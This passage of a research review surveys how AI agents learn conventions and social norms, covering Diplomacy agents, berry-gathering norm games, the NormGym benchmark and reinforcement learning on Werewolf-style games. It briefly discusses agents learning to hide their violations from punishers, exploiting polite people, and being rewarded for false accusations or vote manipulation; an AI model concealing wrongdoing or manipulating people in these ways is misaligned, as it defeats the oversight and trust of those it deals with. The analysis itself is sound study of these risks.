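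People don't all follow one convention. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. Only one agent, CoMeDi, beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Of 5,000 situations CoMeDi encountered while playing with people, 2,349 (47%) clearly matched one particular convention. An agent that had learned only the most popular human convention would have had little guidance in the rest.

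### Diplomacy without messages

A small kitchen allows few sensible ways of working together, so 32 agents may well discover most of them. The board game Diplomacy allows far more. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's designers made sure nobody can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they must form alliances through their moves alone.

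Conventions matter because allies' orders have to match exactly. When one player's army attacks a province, an ally can strengthen the attack by ordering a neighbouring unit to support it, but support for a different attack is useless. Two players who both want to attack a third can therefore fail because each expects the other to lead.

Programs that play Diplomacy traditionally learned from people. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), for example, Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained one on more than 150,000 human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues instead trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They began with a two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but no allies. DORA beat top human players in this version, averaging a score of 78% over 26 games after an adjustment for luck.

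In the seven-player game, the same method gave a different result. If nobody wins outright, players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds, so survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, averaged 11.0%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. DORA was thus strong when the other players were DORAs, but slightly below average among programs that play more like people.

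Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA the same way from a different random start. Each version scored only 3% to 8% when one copy of it played against six copies of the other. Neither had learned anything from people, so human quirks can't explain the low scores. The two training runs had evidently produced incompatible ways of playing.

Starting from human play and then improving it through self-play does not necessarily avoid this problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also tried the approach in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The agent's play drifted away from people's as training went on, and it averaged only 15% in a mixed field of programs. Pure imitation keeps an agent close to human habits, but in games that need planning it tends to produce a weaker player than the people it copies.

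Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had proposed a compromise. Their agent pursues reward but pays a penalty for departing from human-like play:

U = u(π, π′) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

- U is the adjusted score that the agent tries to maximise.
- π is the agent's policy, the probability it gives to each possible move, and π′ stands for the policies of the other players.
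- u(π, π′) is the reward the agent can expect when everybody plays that way.
- τ is the anchor policy, an imitation model's estimate of how likely a person would be to make each move.
- KL(π ‖ τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's policy departs from the anchor. For an agent that always makes the same move, it is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that a person would make that move.
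- λ (lambda) is a number, zero or more, that sets the weight of the penalty. With a very large λ the agent imitates people, and with λ at zero it ignores them and pursues reward alone.

In the example of A and B, two copies of an agent earn 1.0 whichever convention they share, but the penalty for diverging from human play favors B. People play A 10% of the time, so the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, for always playing A and ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, for always playing B. With λ at 0.1, the adjusted scores are 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 for A and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for B. An agent can still learn good moves that people rarely make if λ is small enough. If people make such a move only 1% of the time, the penalty for always making it is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46 with λ at 0.1, which may outweigh the move's benefit, but less than 0.005 with λ at 0.001.

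Combining imitation with planning can predict people better than imitation alone, presumably because people plan ahead. In chess, Jacob and colleagues took a model that imitated fairly strong amateurs and added a search through possible continuations, keeping its choices close to the model's. The combination predicted 54.3% of human moves correctly, up from 53.2% for imitation alone, and also played better.

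For their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues built the penalty into self-play. Each simulated player draws its own λ from a range of values, so the agent prepares for players who stick closely to human habits and for players who optimise more freely. When Diplodocus chooses its own move, it uses a low λ, normally 0.0001, so in effect it plays to win while expecting the others to play like people.

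Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of them was a program but not which one. The table shows the average scores, plus or minus one standard error, and the ranks among the 43 participants with at least five games. The ranks also account for the strength of the opposition.

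| Program | How it used human play | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the penalty, weaker for some simulated players | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to an imitation of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Not at all | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between these three programs and DORA is much larger. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. (Meta, where most of the team worked, later added negotiation in words with an agent called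 Cicero.)

### What human data is still needed for

The kitchen game and Diplomacy differ in how many conventions an agent would have to anticipate, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Strouse and colleagues expected that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large set of training partners. Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents that invent their own way of talking would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained. They noted in 2022 that methods without human data had worked in simplified settings but had not proved competitive with people in large collaborative games.

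However, an agent may need only a little human data. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes a technique by Lerer and Peysakhovich that combines self-play with some observations of the group the agent will join. The observations make self-play more likely to reach the convention the group already uses. They only have to steer the agent towards that convention, because it can learn the rest through self-play. This works best if the group has settled on a convention, and Carroll and colleagues object that people often haven't.

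*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that tries to identify an unfamiliar partner's strategy and adapt to it. In the study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other two agents, one of which had learned the best response to a population of partners. A follow-up, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), includes a harder test in which the partner's strategy changes halfway through the game.

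Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that simply adding more varied training partners often fails to prepare an agent for new ones. Their method blocks some game situations during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect play, and they report that it also works well with people. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the need for arbitrary conventions. Their agents coordinate by attending to the same conspicuous objects, much as two people might both choose to meet under the station clock without discussing it. The researchers report better coordination with unknown partners. With human partners, the approach depends on the person and the agent finding the same things conspicuous.

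These results strengthen the case that an agent can get along with strangers by adapting to them, but they don't show that human data is unnecessary. The need for it probably depends on the task. Training with varied partners can be enough where there are few workable conventions and early mistakes do little harm, as in a simulated kitchen. Human data is much harder to replace where there are countless possible conventions, where people want something other than the official reward, or where the first mistake is serious. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local custom rather than a solution of its own.

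### Why norms of sacrifice are harder

All of this concerns agents that benefit from fitting in. In *Overcooked*, both cooks get the same points, so an agent that knows which way its partner will walk has no reason to get in the way. But many social norms require people to give something up, and in those cases correctly predicting what others will do may make an agent behave worse.

In the bakery example, pushing always earns a higher reward than waiting (8 rather than 6 if the other customer waits), so agents trained there by self-play, each for its own reward, would learn to push. This would be true even of a large and varied set of such agents. If the developers added human data and trained an agent to give the best reply to people who politely wait, it would learn to push past them, because an accurate model of human manners would make it better at exploiting polite people.

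The penalty for departing from human-like play works differently because it applies to the agent's own conduct. If people in the bakery wait 95% of the time, always pushing has a divergence of 3.0 and always waiting has one of 0.05. With λ at 1, pushing is worth 8 − 3.0 = 5.0 and waiting is worth about 5.95, so waiting is better. With λ at 0.0001, the value Diplodocus normally uses for its own moves, the agent pushes. A large λ can thus replace a motive to obey. Language model developers use the same penalty to limit harmful drift during training. But the penalty discourages whatever people rarely do, including harmless oddities and improvements, and it would preserve bad customs just as much as good ones.

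Diplomacy players have conflicting interests and sometimes have to decide whether to stand by an ally. But the rules permit betrayal, so a high score doesn't show whether a player stayed loyal or betrayed an ally at the right moment. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of their DeepMind team's work, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) treat coordination with new partners and adaptation to a society's norms as separate problems, and give Fictitious Co-Play as their example of coordination.

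Even a selfish agent could learn to wait from people's glares and complaints, but only if its training environment included such reactions. The cooks in *Overcooked* can do little more than block each other, so an agent trained there gets almost no practice at recognising disapproval.

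## Can an agent work out a group's norms from who gets punished?

In a bakery where nobody jumps the queue and nobody wears yellow, a newcomer can't tell from watching which of these is a norm until somebody jumps the queue and the others glare. Even then, she can't be sure exactly what the rule is, because the offence might have been jumping the queue, pushing past an old man, or shouting.

Several teams have built games to test how well an agent can solve this problem. In most of these games, agents can react to violations, which the cooks in *Overcooked* couldn't do. The communities consist entirely of programs, though people joined one of them as newcomers.

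### Learning to punish as the group does

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents in a game called Allelopathic Harvest. Sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries, and can either eat berries or spend time replanting patches in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so all the agents would eat better if they settled on one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant.

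An agent can fire a beam at anyone within a short range. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from it. Each agent's colour shows what it last planted, and eating can turn the agent grey, so an onlooker can spot a freeloader without having watched it.

The agents learn in the following way:

1. Whenever one agent has another in range, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives all of these records, including those of encounters it didn't witness.
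2. Each agent uses the records to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Given a picture of the scene, the classifier estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire.
3. The agent gets a bonus, α, if it fires when its classifier puts that probability at 50% or more, and a penalty, β, if it fires when the probability is lower. Holding fire earns neither.
4. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error how to get berries. Hits cost it time and points, so it also learns to avoid whatever provokes them.

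In the main experiments β was twice α, so firing at the wrong target carried a heavy penalty. The agents have a built-in incentive to punish as the group does, but they get no bonus for complying with the norm, so they comply only because the others punish.

The group can develop a norm without being given one. Suppose that early in training, by chance, agents fire at grey agents slightly more often than at red ones. The classifiers learn this difference, the bonus leads everyone to fire at grey agents more often, and the next batch of records contains a stronger pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

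In groups with the classifier, a single colour ended up covering more than half the field on average over 20 training runs. These groups also earned more than groups of otherwise similar agents without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. They fired about as often as the other groups, so the improvement must have come from their choice of targets. In a second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, because apples stopped growing if they cleaned both equally. The classifier raised earnings in that game too, but the agents fired more.

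Agents also fire for selfish reasons, such as driving a rival away from a berry, and these shots are recorded as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that their agents may first have learned a rule as simple as firing at anyone who might compete for a visible berry. The classifier learns what provokes attacks, whether or not they express disapproval of the target's conduct.

The researchers also changed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. When each agent trained only on encounters it had seen itself, groups still did better than those without a classifier, but not as well as before. A newcomer to a real town would be in this weaker position, because towns don't keep a shared record of every time someone shows disapproval.

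The other change was to let the classifiers keep learning after 50 million steps, when the researchers normally froze them. Earnings shot up and then fell quickly. The researchers aren't sure why, but one of their suggestions is that once nobody breaks the norm, there are no more punishments to learn from, and the neural network may gradually forget the norm.

### Why a pointless rule can help

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to create a norm while learning to enforce and obey it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the norm in advance, which separated creating a norm from learning to enforce and obey it.

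Eight agents at a time look for coloured berries, which are plentiful and worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act, and then it reduces the value of every further berry to 1 point. If an agent eats a berry every five steps, it will have eaten about 20 others by then, so it will struggle to work out which one poisoned it.

A norm against eating the poisonous berry could solve this problem, because punishment arrives much sooner than the poison takes effect. The researchers compared three versions of the game:

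- With no rules, agents can fire a punishing beam at one another, but this costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35.
- With the important rule, an agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who punishes it gains 15 points instead of losing 20.
- With an added silly rule, the same thing also happens to an agent that eats one particular harmless berry.

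A silly rule is an arbitrary norm that a group enforces even though breaking it does no direct harm, such as a rule about which hat to wear. In this game, such a rule would seem only to hurt the group. It puts a good berry off limits, and each punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, because the target loses 35 and the punisher gains 15.

Agents earned more with the important rule than with no rules, and more still when the silly rule was added. Köster and colleagues argue that the silly rule helps because it gives agents more offenders to practise punishing. To punish, an agent has to notice a changed colour, get within range, aim and fire, and these steps are the same whichever berry the offender ate. Better enforcement then teaches all the agents to leave the poisonous berry alone. Learning to comply doesn't carry over between norms in the same way, because knowing to avoid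 pink berries doesn't help an agent avoid blue ones.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, used a game with 24 colours of berry. If an untrained agent eats all colours equally often, about 4% of its meals are violations when one colour is taboo, and about 8% when two are. The other agents therefore get twice as much practice at enforcement. The silly rule improved results in the middle stages of learning, which suggests that it mainly speeds learning up.

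The game helped the agents a lot by changing violators' colour and rewarding others for punishing them. Without the colour change, an agent would have to judge whether a neighbour had broken a rule. If it is right with probability q, its expected gain from punishing is 15q − 20(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 20/35, or about 57%. An agent that is only half sure would do better not to punish, and a group of such agents would have no working norm. The punished agent has a harder task because it can't see its own colour change, so it has to work out what it did wrong.

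### Inferring rules without any punishment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan removed punishment. Their learner uses the Bayesian reasoning described earlier, which treats an act against self-interest as evidence of a norm. It starts with 68 candidate norms and a low belief in each. It then watches three experienced agents gather apples around a river that gets dirtier over time, and updates all 68 beliefs after every step.

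The experienced agents follow up to five norms. One forbids taking apples from somebody else's territory, and another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. After watching for 300 steps, the learner had picked up most of the norms, while earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. Much of the difference arises because the designers gave the learner a model of how its world works and a list of possible norms that included the correct ones.

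With all five norms in force, the learner found 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it came to believe in were real, so it held about 13 norms, of which roughly four were correct. Some of the false norms were near-copies of real ones, for example with a different pollution threshold. Others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners kept the river from ever getting more than 55% polluted, so the learner never saw anyone move when pollution was above that level, and concluded that moving was then forbidden. Punishment could have helped here, because nobody would have punished an agent for moving.

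The learner also missed a norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only about 40%. A human who saw a farmer running after a cleaner with an apple might have understood what the farmer was trying to do.

In another experiment, agents had limited lifespans, and newcomers replaced those that died. A ban on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But duties specific to a role disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, probably in part because a newcomer had only one other agent in that role to learn from.

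### NormGym

Designers can't supply a list of 68 candidate norms for every community an agent might enter. Li and colleagues therefore built NormGym to test normative competence, the ability to infer a group's norms from how its members behave and what they punish, and to adjust to those norms. They mainly tested language models, which can formulate their own rules in words.

The newcomer is one of six to ten agents in a café. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Everyone is subject to a rule that the newcomer isn't told, and a red X appears for one step on any agent that breaks it. The other agents know the rule and follow it, except for one that ignores it, so the newcomer always has some violations to watch.

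There are 50 rules, all arbitrary, in four families:

- Access rules say where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure rules say how or when they may act. For example, nobody may move on odd-numbered turns.
- Coordination rules give the shape of the queue, which may zigzag or bend.
- Allocation rules say who gets what. For example, each of three social groups, which differ in shirt colour, must sit in its own area.

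The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At each step it chooses a move and updates its best guess. It then takes its final guess into three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues define its reward as follows:

reward = task reward − λ × sanction

The sanction is 1 if the newcomer has just broken the rule and 0 otherwise, and the penalty λ is 20 points. Each goal adds 10 points and each step subtracts 0.1. The table shows results for the three new episodes in the café. Task success gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals, while joint success requires reaching both without breaking the rule.

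| Newcomer | Joint success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, a small open model | 3.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 99.7% |

What the best models learned mostly carried over to new places, where Claude Opus 5 still reached 51.3%.

Li and colleagues also report a human score of 88.0%, but it counts only the best performance on each rule. They recruited 50 people and gave each of them two of 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule. If each of the four had an even chance of working out a rule, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. The human score therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, as intended, but not whether an average person would beat Claude Opus 5.

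The models' guesses about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they had seen someone else break it, and hardly at all after they had seen others comply. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped it only when it was penalized itself. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

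In a real community, an agent that learns norms by violating them usually harms someone else in the process. Learning this way is also slow where violations are serious, since nobody would let a care robot move residents to find out which ones mustn't be moved.

The stronger models' guesses improved over about the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations and penalties continued. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the guesses, and human raters agreed with about 70% of its grades. Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, the models also inferred too many rules. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more when there was only one, and 43% of the rules it listed had no basis in the real rule. The extra rules may not have lowered its score much, because an agent can avoid several harmless things and still obey the real rule.

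Li and colleagues also checked whether the models were just copying everyone else. They took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave the other agents a harmless shared habit, such as pausing after every move. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight rules. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of queueing and missed the real rule, which was about a door.

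Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, with about 4 billion weights, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the rule raised its joint success rate from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). Its accuracy at judging moves under unfamiliar rules rose from 53.4%, barely better than guessing, to 83.6%. Yet when it had to learn a new rule by interacting with the agents, it still made almost no use of what happened to others. A larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

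### When does a sanction deter?

An agent that has found the norm still needs a reason to obey it. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes enforcement as a way to offset what an agent gains by breaking a norm. For an agent that cares only about its own reward, complying pays when

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction > gain from the violation

In the bakery, pushing past a waiting customer is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6, so pushing gains 2. Glares and complaints subtract 6. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the chance of being sanctioned for pushing is above 2/6, or one in three.

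| Chance of a sanction | Expected payoff from pushing | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 − 6 = 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 8 − 3 = 5 | 6 |
| 25% | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 | 6 |
| 0% | 8 | 6 |

By the same calculation, punishment in the artificial worlds is harsh. In Köster and colleagues' game, eating a forbidden but harmless berry earns 4 points and being punished loses 35, so punishing one violation in eight is enough to deter players. In NormGym, a shortcut that saves 15 steps is worth 1.5 points and the penalty for a violation is 20, so punishing 8% of violations would be enough, but NormGym punishes all of them.

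These calculations assume that the agent knows which act brings the sanction. Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents, each on a single rule for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler of their two designs always completed its task, but did so without breaking the rule only 6.7% of the time. With the penalties, it completed the task only 10.7% of the time, and did so without breaking the rule 8.0% of the time. It spent more than half its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing else.

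Standing still can be sensible for an agent that doesn't understand why it is being penalized. Suppose an agent can reach both goals in 30 steps but will break the rule twice on the way. It earns 20 points for the goals and loses 40 for the violations and 3 for the steps, for a total of −23. If it stands still for all 100 steps, it loses only 10. A larger penalty would make standing still even more attractive without helping the agent learn the rule.

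### A price or a norm

Even an agent that complies perfectly may have learned only what punishment to expect for violations. In the table above, such an agent waits its turn as long as at least a third of those who push in get glares. It pushes in when the only other customer is short-sighted, or when the bread is worth more than usual. Someone who has accepted the norm would hesitate in both cases. As long as sanctions stay frequent and the stakes stay the same, the two behave alike, so an observer can't tell them apart.

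*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes measuring the difference by how strongly a person's compliance depends on outside rewards. One could test a machine the same way, by making sanctions rarer or violations more profitable and recording when it stops complying. The results would probably differ across the experiments, because their designers gave the agents different reasons to comply.

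| Experiment | Source of the norm | Source of sanctions | Why the agents comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The agents' own early behaviour | Other learning agents | To avoid hits |
| Köster and colleagues | The experimenters | Other learning agents, for reward | To avoid punishment |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Experienced agents | None | A built-in cost of breaking norms |
| Li and colleagues | The experimenters | The game itself | A penalty in the reward |

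Only Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents would keep obeying norms when nobody could punish them, because their designers built them to subtract from the value of any act they believe breaks a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that building in this motive is often reasonable, because people can give machines a motive to comply and only need them to learn what the norms are. But because the motive is built in, their experiment can't show whether contact with a community would produce it.

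Vinitsky and colleagues' agents would punish freeloaders even if it brought them no berries, as committed members of a community do. But they have no motive apart from berries to refrain from freeloading themselves.

An agent that learns from punishment can also learn to hide its violations, since hiding them reduces its expected punishment just as complying does, and neither is rewarded over the other. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents judge one another by colour, and an agent can change its colour with a single planting. A grey freeloader could therefore plant one berry in the approved colour whenever others began to punish it. Vinitsky and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but a reward-seeking agent would have a strong incentive to learn it.

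### When people do the sanctioning

Vinitsky and colleagues designed their system so that people could in principle join, but their experiments used only artificial agents. The people in NormGym were newcomers who received sanctions but never gave any. LambdaMOO's users punished Cobot, but they did so to train it to their individual tastes.

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it hasn't practised with. A 2018 framework for teaching social behaviour in this setting lets people give separate signals for "unacceptable" and "ineffective". If a robot waiter brings the soup late, and later reaches across a diner's plate, the diner may frown both times. A robot that treats both frowns as the same kind of negative number can make up for rudeness with speed. If it loses 5 points for being rude and earns 2 for each quick delivery, three quick deliveries outweigh one rude act.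 With separate signals, designers can treat rudeness as unacceptable however fast the robot is.

Agents in the games can at least be certain when they see a sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that everyone knows which events express disapproval, and NormGym's red X is unmistakable. Human societies, however, differ substantially in their informal rules about how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls these rules "metanorms" and investigates whether people can learn them by watching others. An AI system interacting with people would have to learn them too, because a raised eyebrow that is a greeting in one place may be a reprimand in another.

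In other ways, people may be easier to learn from than a beam or a red X, because they often explain themselves. *Punish and Voice* describes a laboratory game in which people could contribute to a common fund, and different groups could punish, send messages or use sanctions. Its full title gives the result as "Punishment Enhances Cooperation when Combined with Norm-Signalling". The researchers also simulated the game with agents that weigh self-interest against how prominent the norm is. If people need to be told what a punishment is for, a machine that knows less about their customs presumably needs the same explanation.

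A language model could make good use of such explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol doubled its score in NormGym when it was told the rule, and a customer who says "there's a queue, you know" reveals most of the rule. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how well a language model could learn from people who explain their objections. But its sanctions are immediate, public and always correct, so it may also overestimate how well a model would learn from people who don't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier and that real norms change.

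### The same method learns bad norms

Nothing in these methods favours good norms over bad ones. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier learns to predict whatever the group punishes. Some of their groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. If a favourite berry is worth 2 points and any other 1, an all-red or all-green field averages 1.5 points per berry, because half the agents get their favourite, while an all-blue field averages 1. The agents in these groups learned their norm as well as agents in other groups did, and they punished anyone who planted a better colour. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

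Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan saw something similar when they put three learners together with no norms to start with. The learners tried out possible norms, took one another's compliance as evidence for them, and ended up agreeing on a set, many of which served no purpose. The researchers put this down to the built-in motive to comply, which makes an agent trustworthy when nobody is watching but also keeps useless or harmful norms going as readily as good ones.

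If, as Köster and colleagues' result suggests, practice at enforcing a rule about harmless berries makes agents better at enforcing a rule about poison, it should also make them better at enforcing a harmful rule, such as one against befriending outsiders. An agent that hasn't worked out which berry is poisonous can't tell the important rule from the silly one.

NormGym contains rules that would be objectionable in a real café. Some assign seats or exits by social group, and one bars members of different groups from sharing an area. Li and colleagues chose these as arbitrary patterns to test whether a model can keep track of who belongs where. But a model gets the same credit for learning to segregate customers as for learning to queue. A better score means it is better at finding out what a community enforces, a skill that is just as useful in an abusive community as in a decent one.

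A machine that enforces norms could also keep alive a norm that people were about to drop. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes the risk that robots perpetuate outdated norms, for example because they learned parenting norms from old children's stories. Learning from current sanctions should reduce this problem, but reliable enforcement could bring it back. Suppose people still object to a quarter of the violations of a fading norm, and that violators gain 2 points from each violation but lose 6 if sanctioned. The expected loss is 1.5, less than the gain, so the norm will probably disappear. If machines that have correctly learned the norm then independently object to half of all violations, the chance of at least one objection rises from 25% to 62.5%. Even if two objections are no worse for the violator than one, the expected loss rises to 3.75, and people would start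 complying again with a norm that most of them had stopped caring about.

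## Does winning at multiplayer games teach cooperation?

In NormGym and the berry games, the designers rewarded agents for punishing correctly or penalized them for breaking a rule. It would be simpler to reward an agent only for how the game ends. If nobody can win without allies, the agent has to learn to get along with them, and the designers don't have to define what that involves.

What the agent learns depends on how its interests relate to the other players'. The cooks in *Overcooked* share a score, so whatever helps one helps the other. Two poker players have opposite interests. In *Diplomacy*, another player may be an ally for years of game time and then a target. A reward for winning encourages cooperation only as far as cooperation helps the agent win.

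Social skill is also easy to mistake for willingness to cooperate. In the bakery, a customer who is good at predicting politeness may just take advantage of it. Win rates measure skill but are weak evidence of willingness. When cooperating would make an agent lose, rewarding wins trains it not to cooperate.

### Learning to win hidden-role games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on three games in which some players have secret roles. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves know each other and hide among four villagers. Each night the werewolves kill somebody, and one villager, the Seer, learns whether a particular player is a werewolf. Each day the survivors each speak once, then vote on whom to execute. The villagers win once both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves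 win once they make up at least half of the survivors. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the quality of the conversation.

The researchers mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it in two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce examples. These were turns by three stronger models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B), taken only from games that those models had won.
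2. In reinforcement learning, the model played one seat. Frozen copies of the fine-tuned model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other team. The model played each starting position eight times, and training then made its turns from won games more likely and its turns from lost games less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how unusual the result was:

score for every turn in a game = (reward − average reward over the eight games) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

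Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the model wins two of the eight games. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each turn scores about 1.7 in a won game and −0.6 in a lost one. If the model wins all eight, every turn scores zero and the model learns nothing from those games. Because all turns in a game get the same score, training reinforces a false accusation in a won game as much as the remark that won it.

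The table shows how often each model won against Gemma-3-27B when it controlled a whole team.

| Model | Three training games | Three unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, given strategy guides written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after both stages | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 58.1% | 57.8% |

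Imitating winners helped only in the games that the examples came from, while reinforcement learning also helped in unfamiliar games. But 54.4% is close to a best case, because the researchers report the main run at the point where it did best in the unfamiliar games. After 60 more rounds of training, its score in those games had dropped to 44.7%, although it was still improving in the training games. A second run with the same settings reached only 38.1% at the same point in training, and ten runs with a lighter version of the training ended at 45.8% on average. The usual gain from reinforcement learning in unfamiliar games may therefore be nearer to 6 percentage points than to 15.

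Players on the majority side began to behave more like good teammates. Seers announced what they had found in 63% of cases, compared with 35% after fine-tuning alone. Calls to vote against a named player rose from 8% to 32% of speeches, and in the training games the share of votes cast against a hidden player rose from 63% to 82%. The model also cited specific evidence more often in some games. He and colleagues see this openness, checking of claims and coordination as signs of stronger social intelligence. Some of the improvement must be general, because the majority side also won more often against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training (57% of games, up from 41%).

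None of this required willingness to cooperate when doing so leaves a player worse off. Teammates in these games win or lose together, so a villager who dies still wins if the village does. The researchers also entered their models in a tournament of 17 competitive games. The gains there came mostly from hidden-role games, with some from bargaining. Performance did not change significantly in the games that can be written as a payoff table like the bakery's.

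The trained model also coordinated in an odd way, by repeating earlier speeches. In one test game, the Seer complained that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated most of the speech word for word, and all four then voted out a werewolf. Near-copies of earlier speeches made up 43% of the trained model's speeches, compared with 19% before reinforcement learning. Copying was an effective way to coordinate votes because every team member was the same model. In this respect, it resembled the private conventions that agents develop in self-play. It might fail badly with human teammates, but no people played in these games.

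Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, gained much less from rewarding wins. In their version of Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88, where 1 would mean winning every game, and then fell to about 0.38. Rewards for particular skills worked better. When they rewarded one model for working out which side each player was on in Avalon, another hidden-role game, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. The two teams used different models and games, so it's hard to say why their results differ. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B imitated winners before it started learning from wins and losses.

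Zhang and colleagues also rewarded models for steering other players' votes, and people rated the resulting play as more persuasive and socially useful. But a model can use this ability to protect a werewolf as well as to expose one.

### Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo

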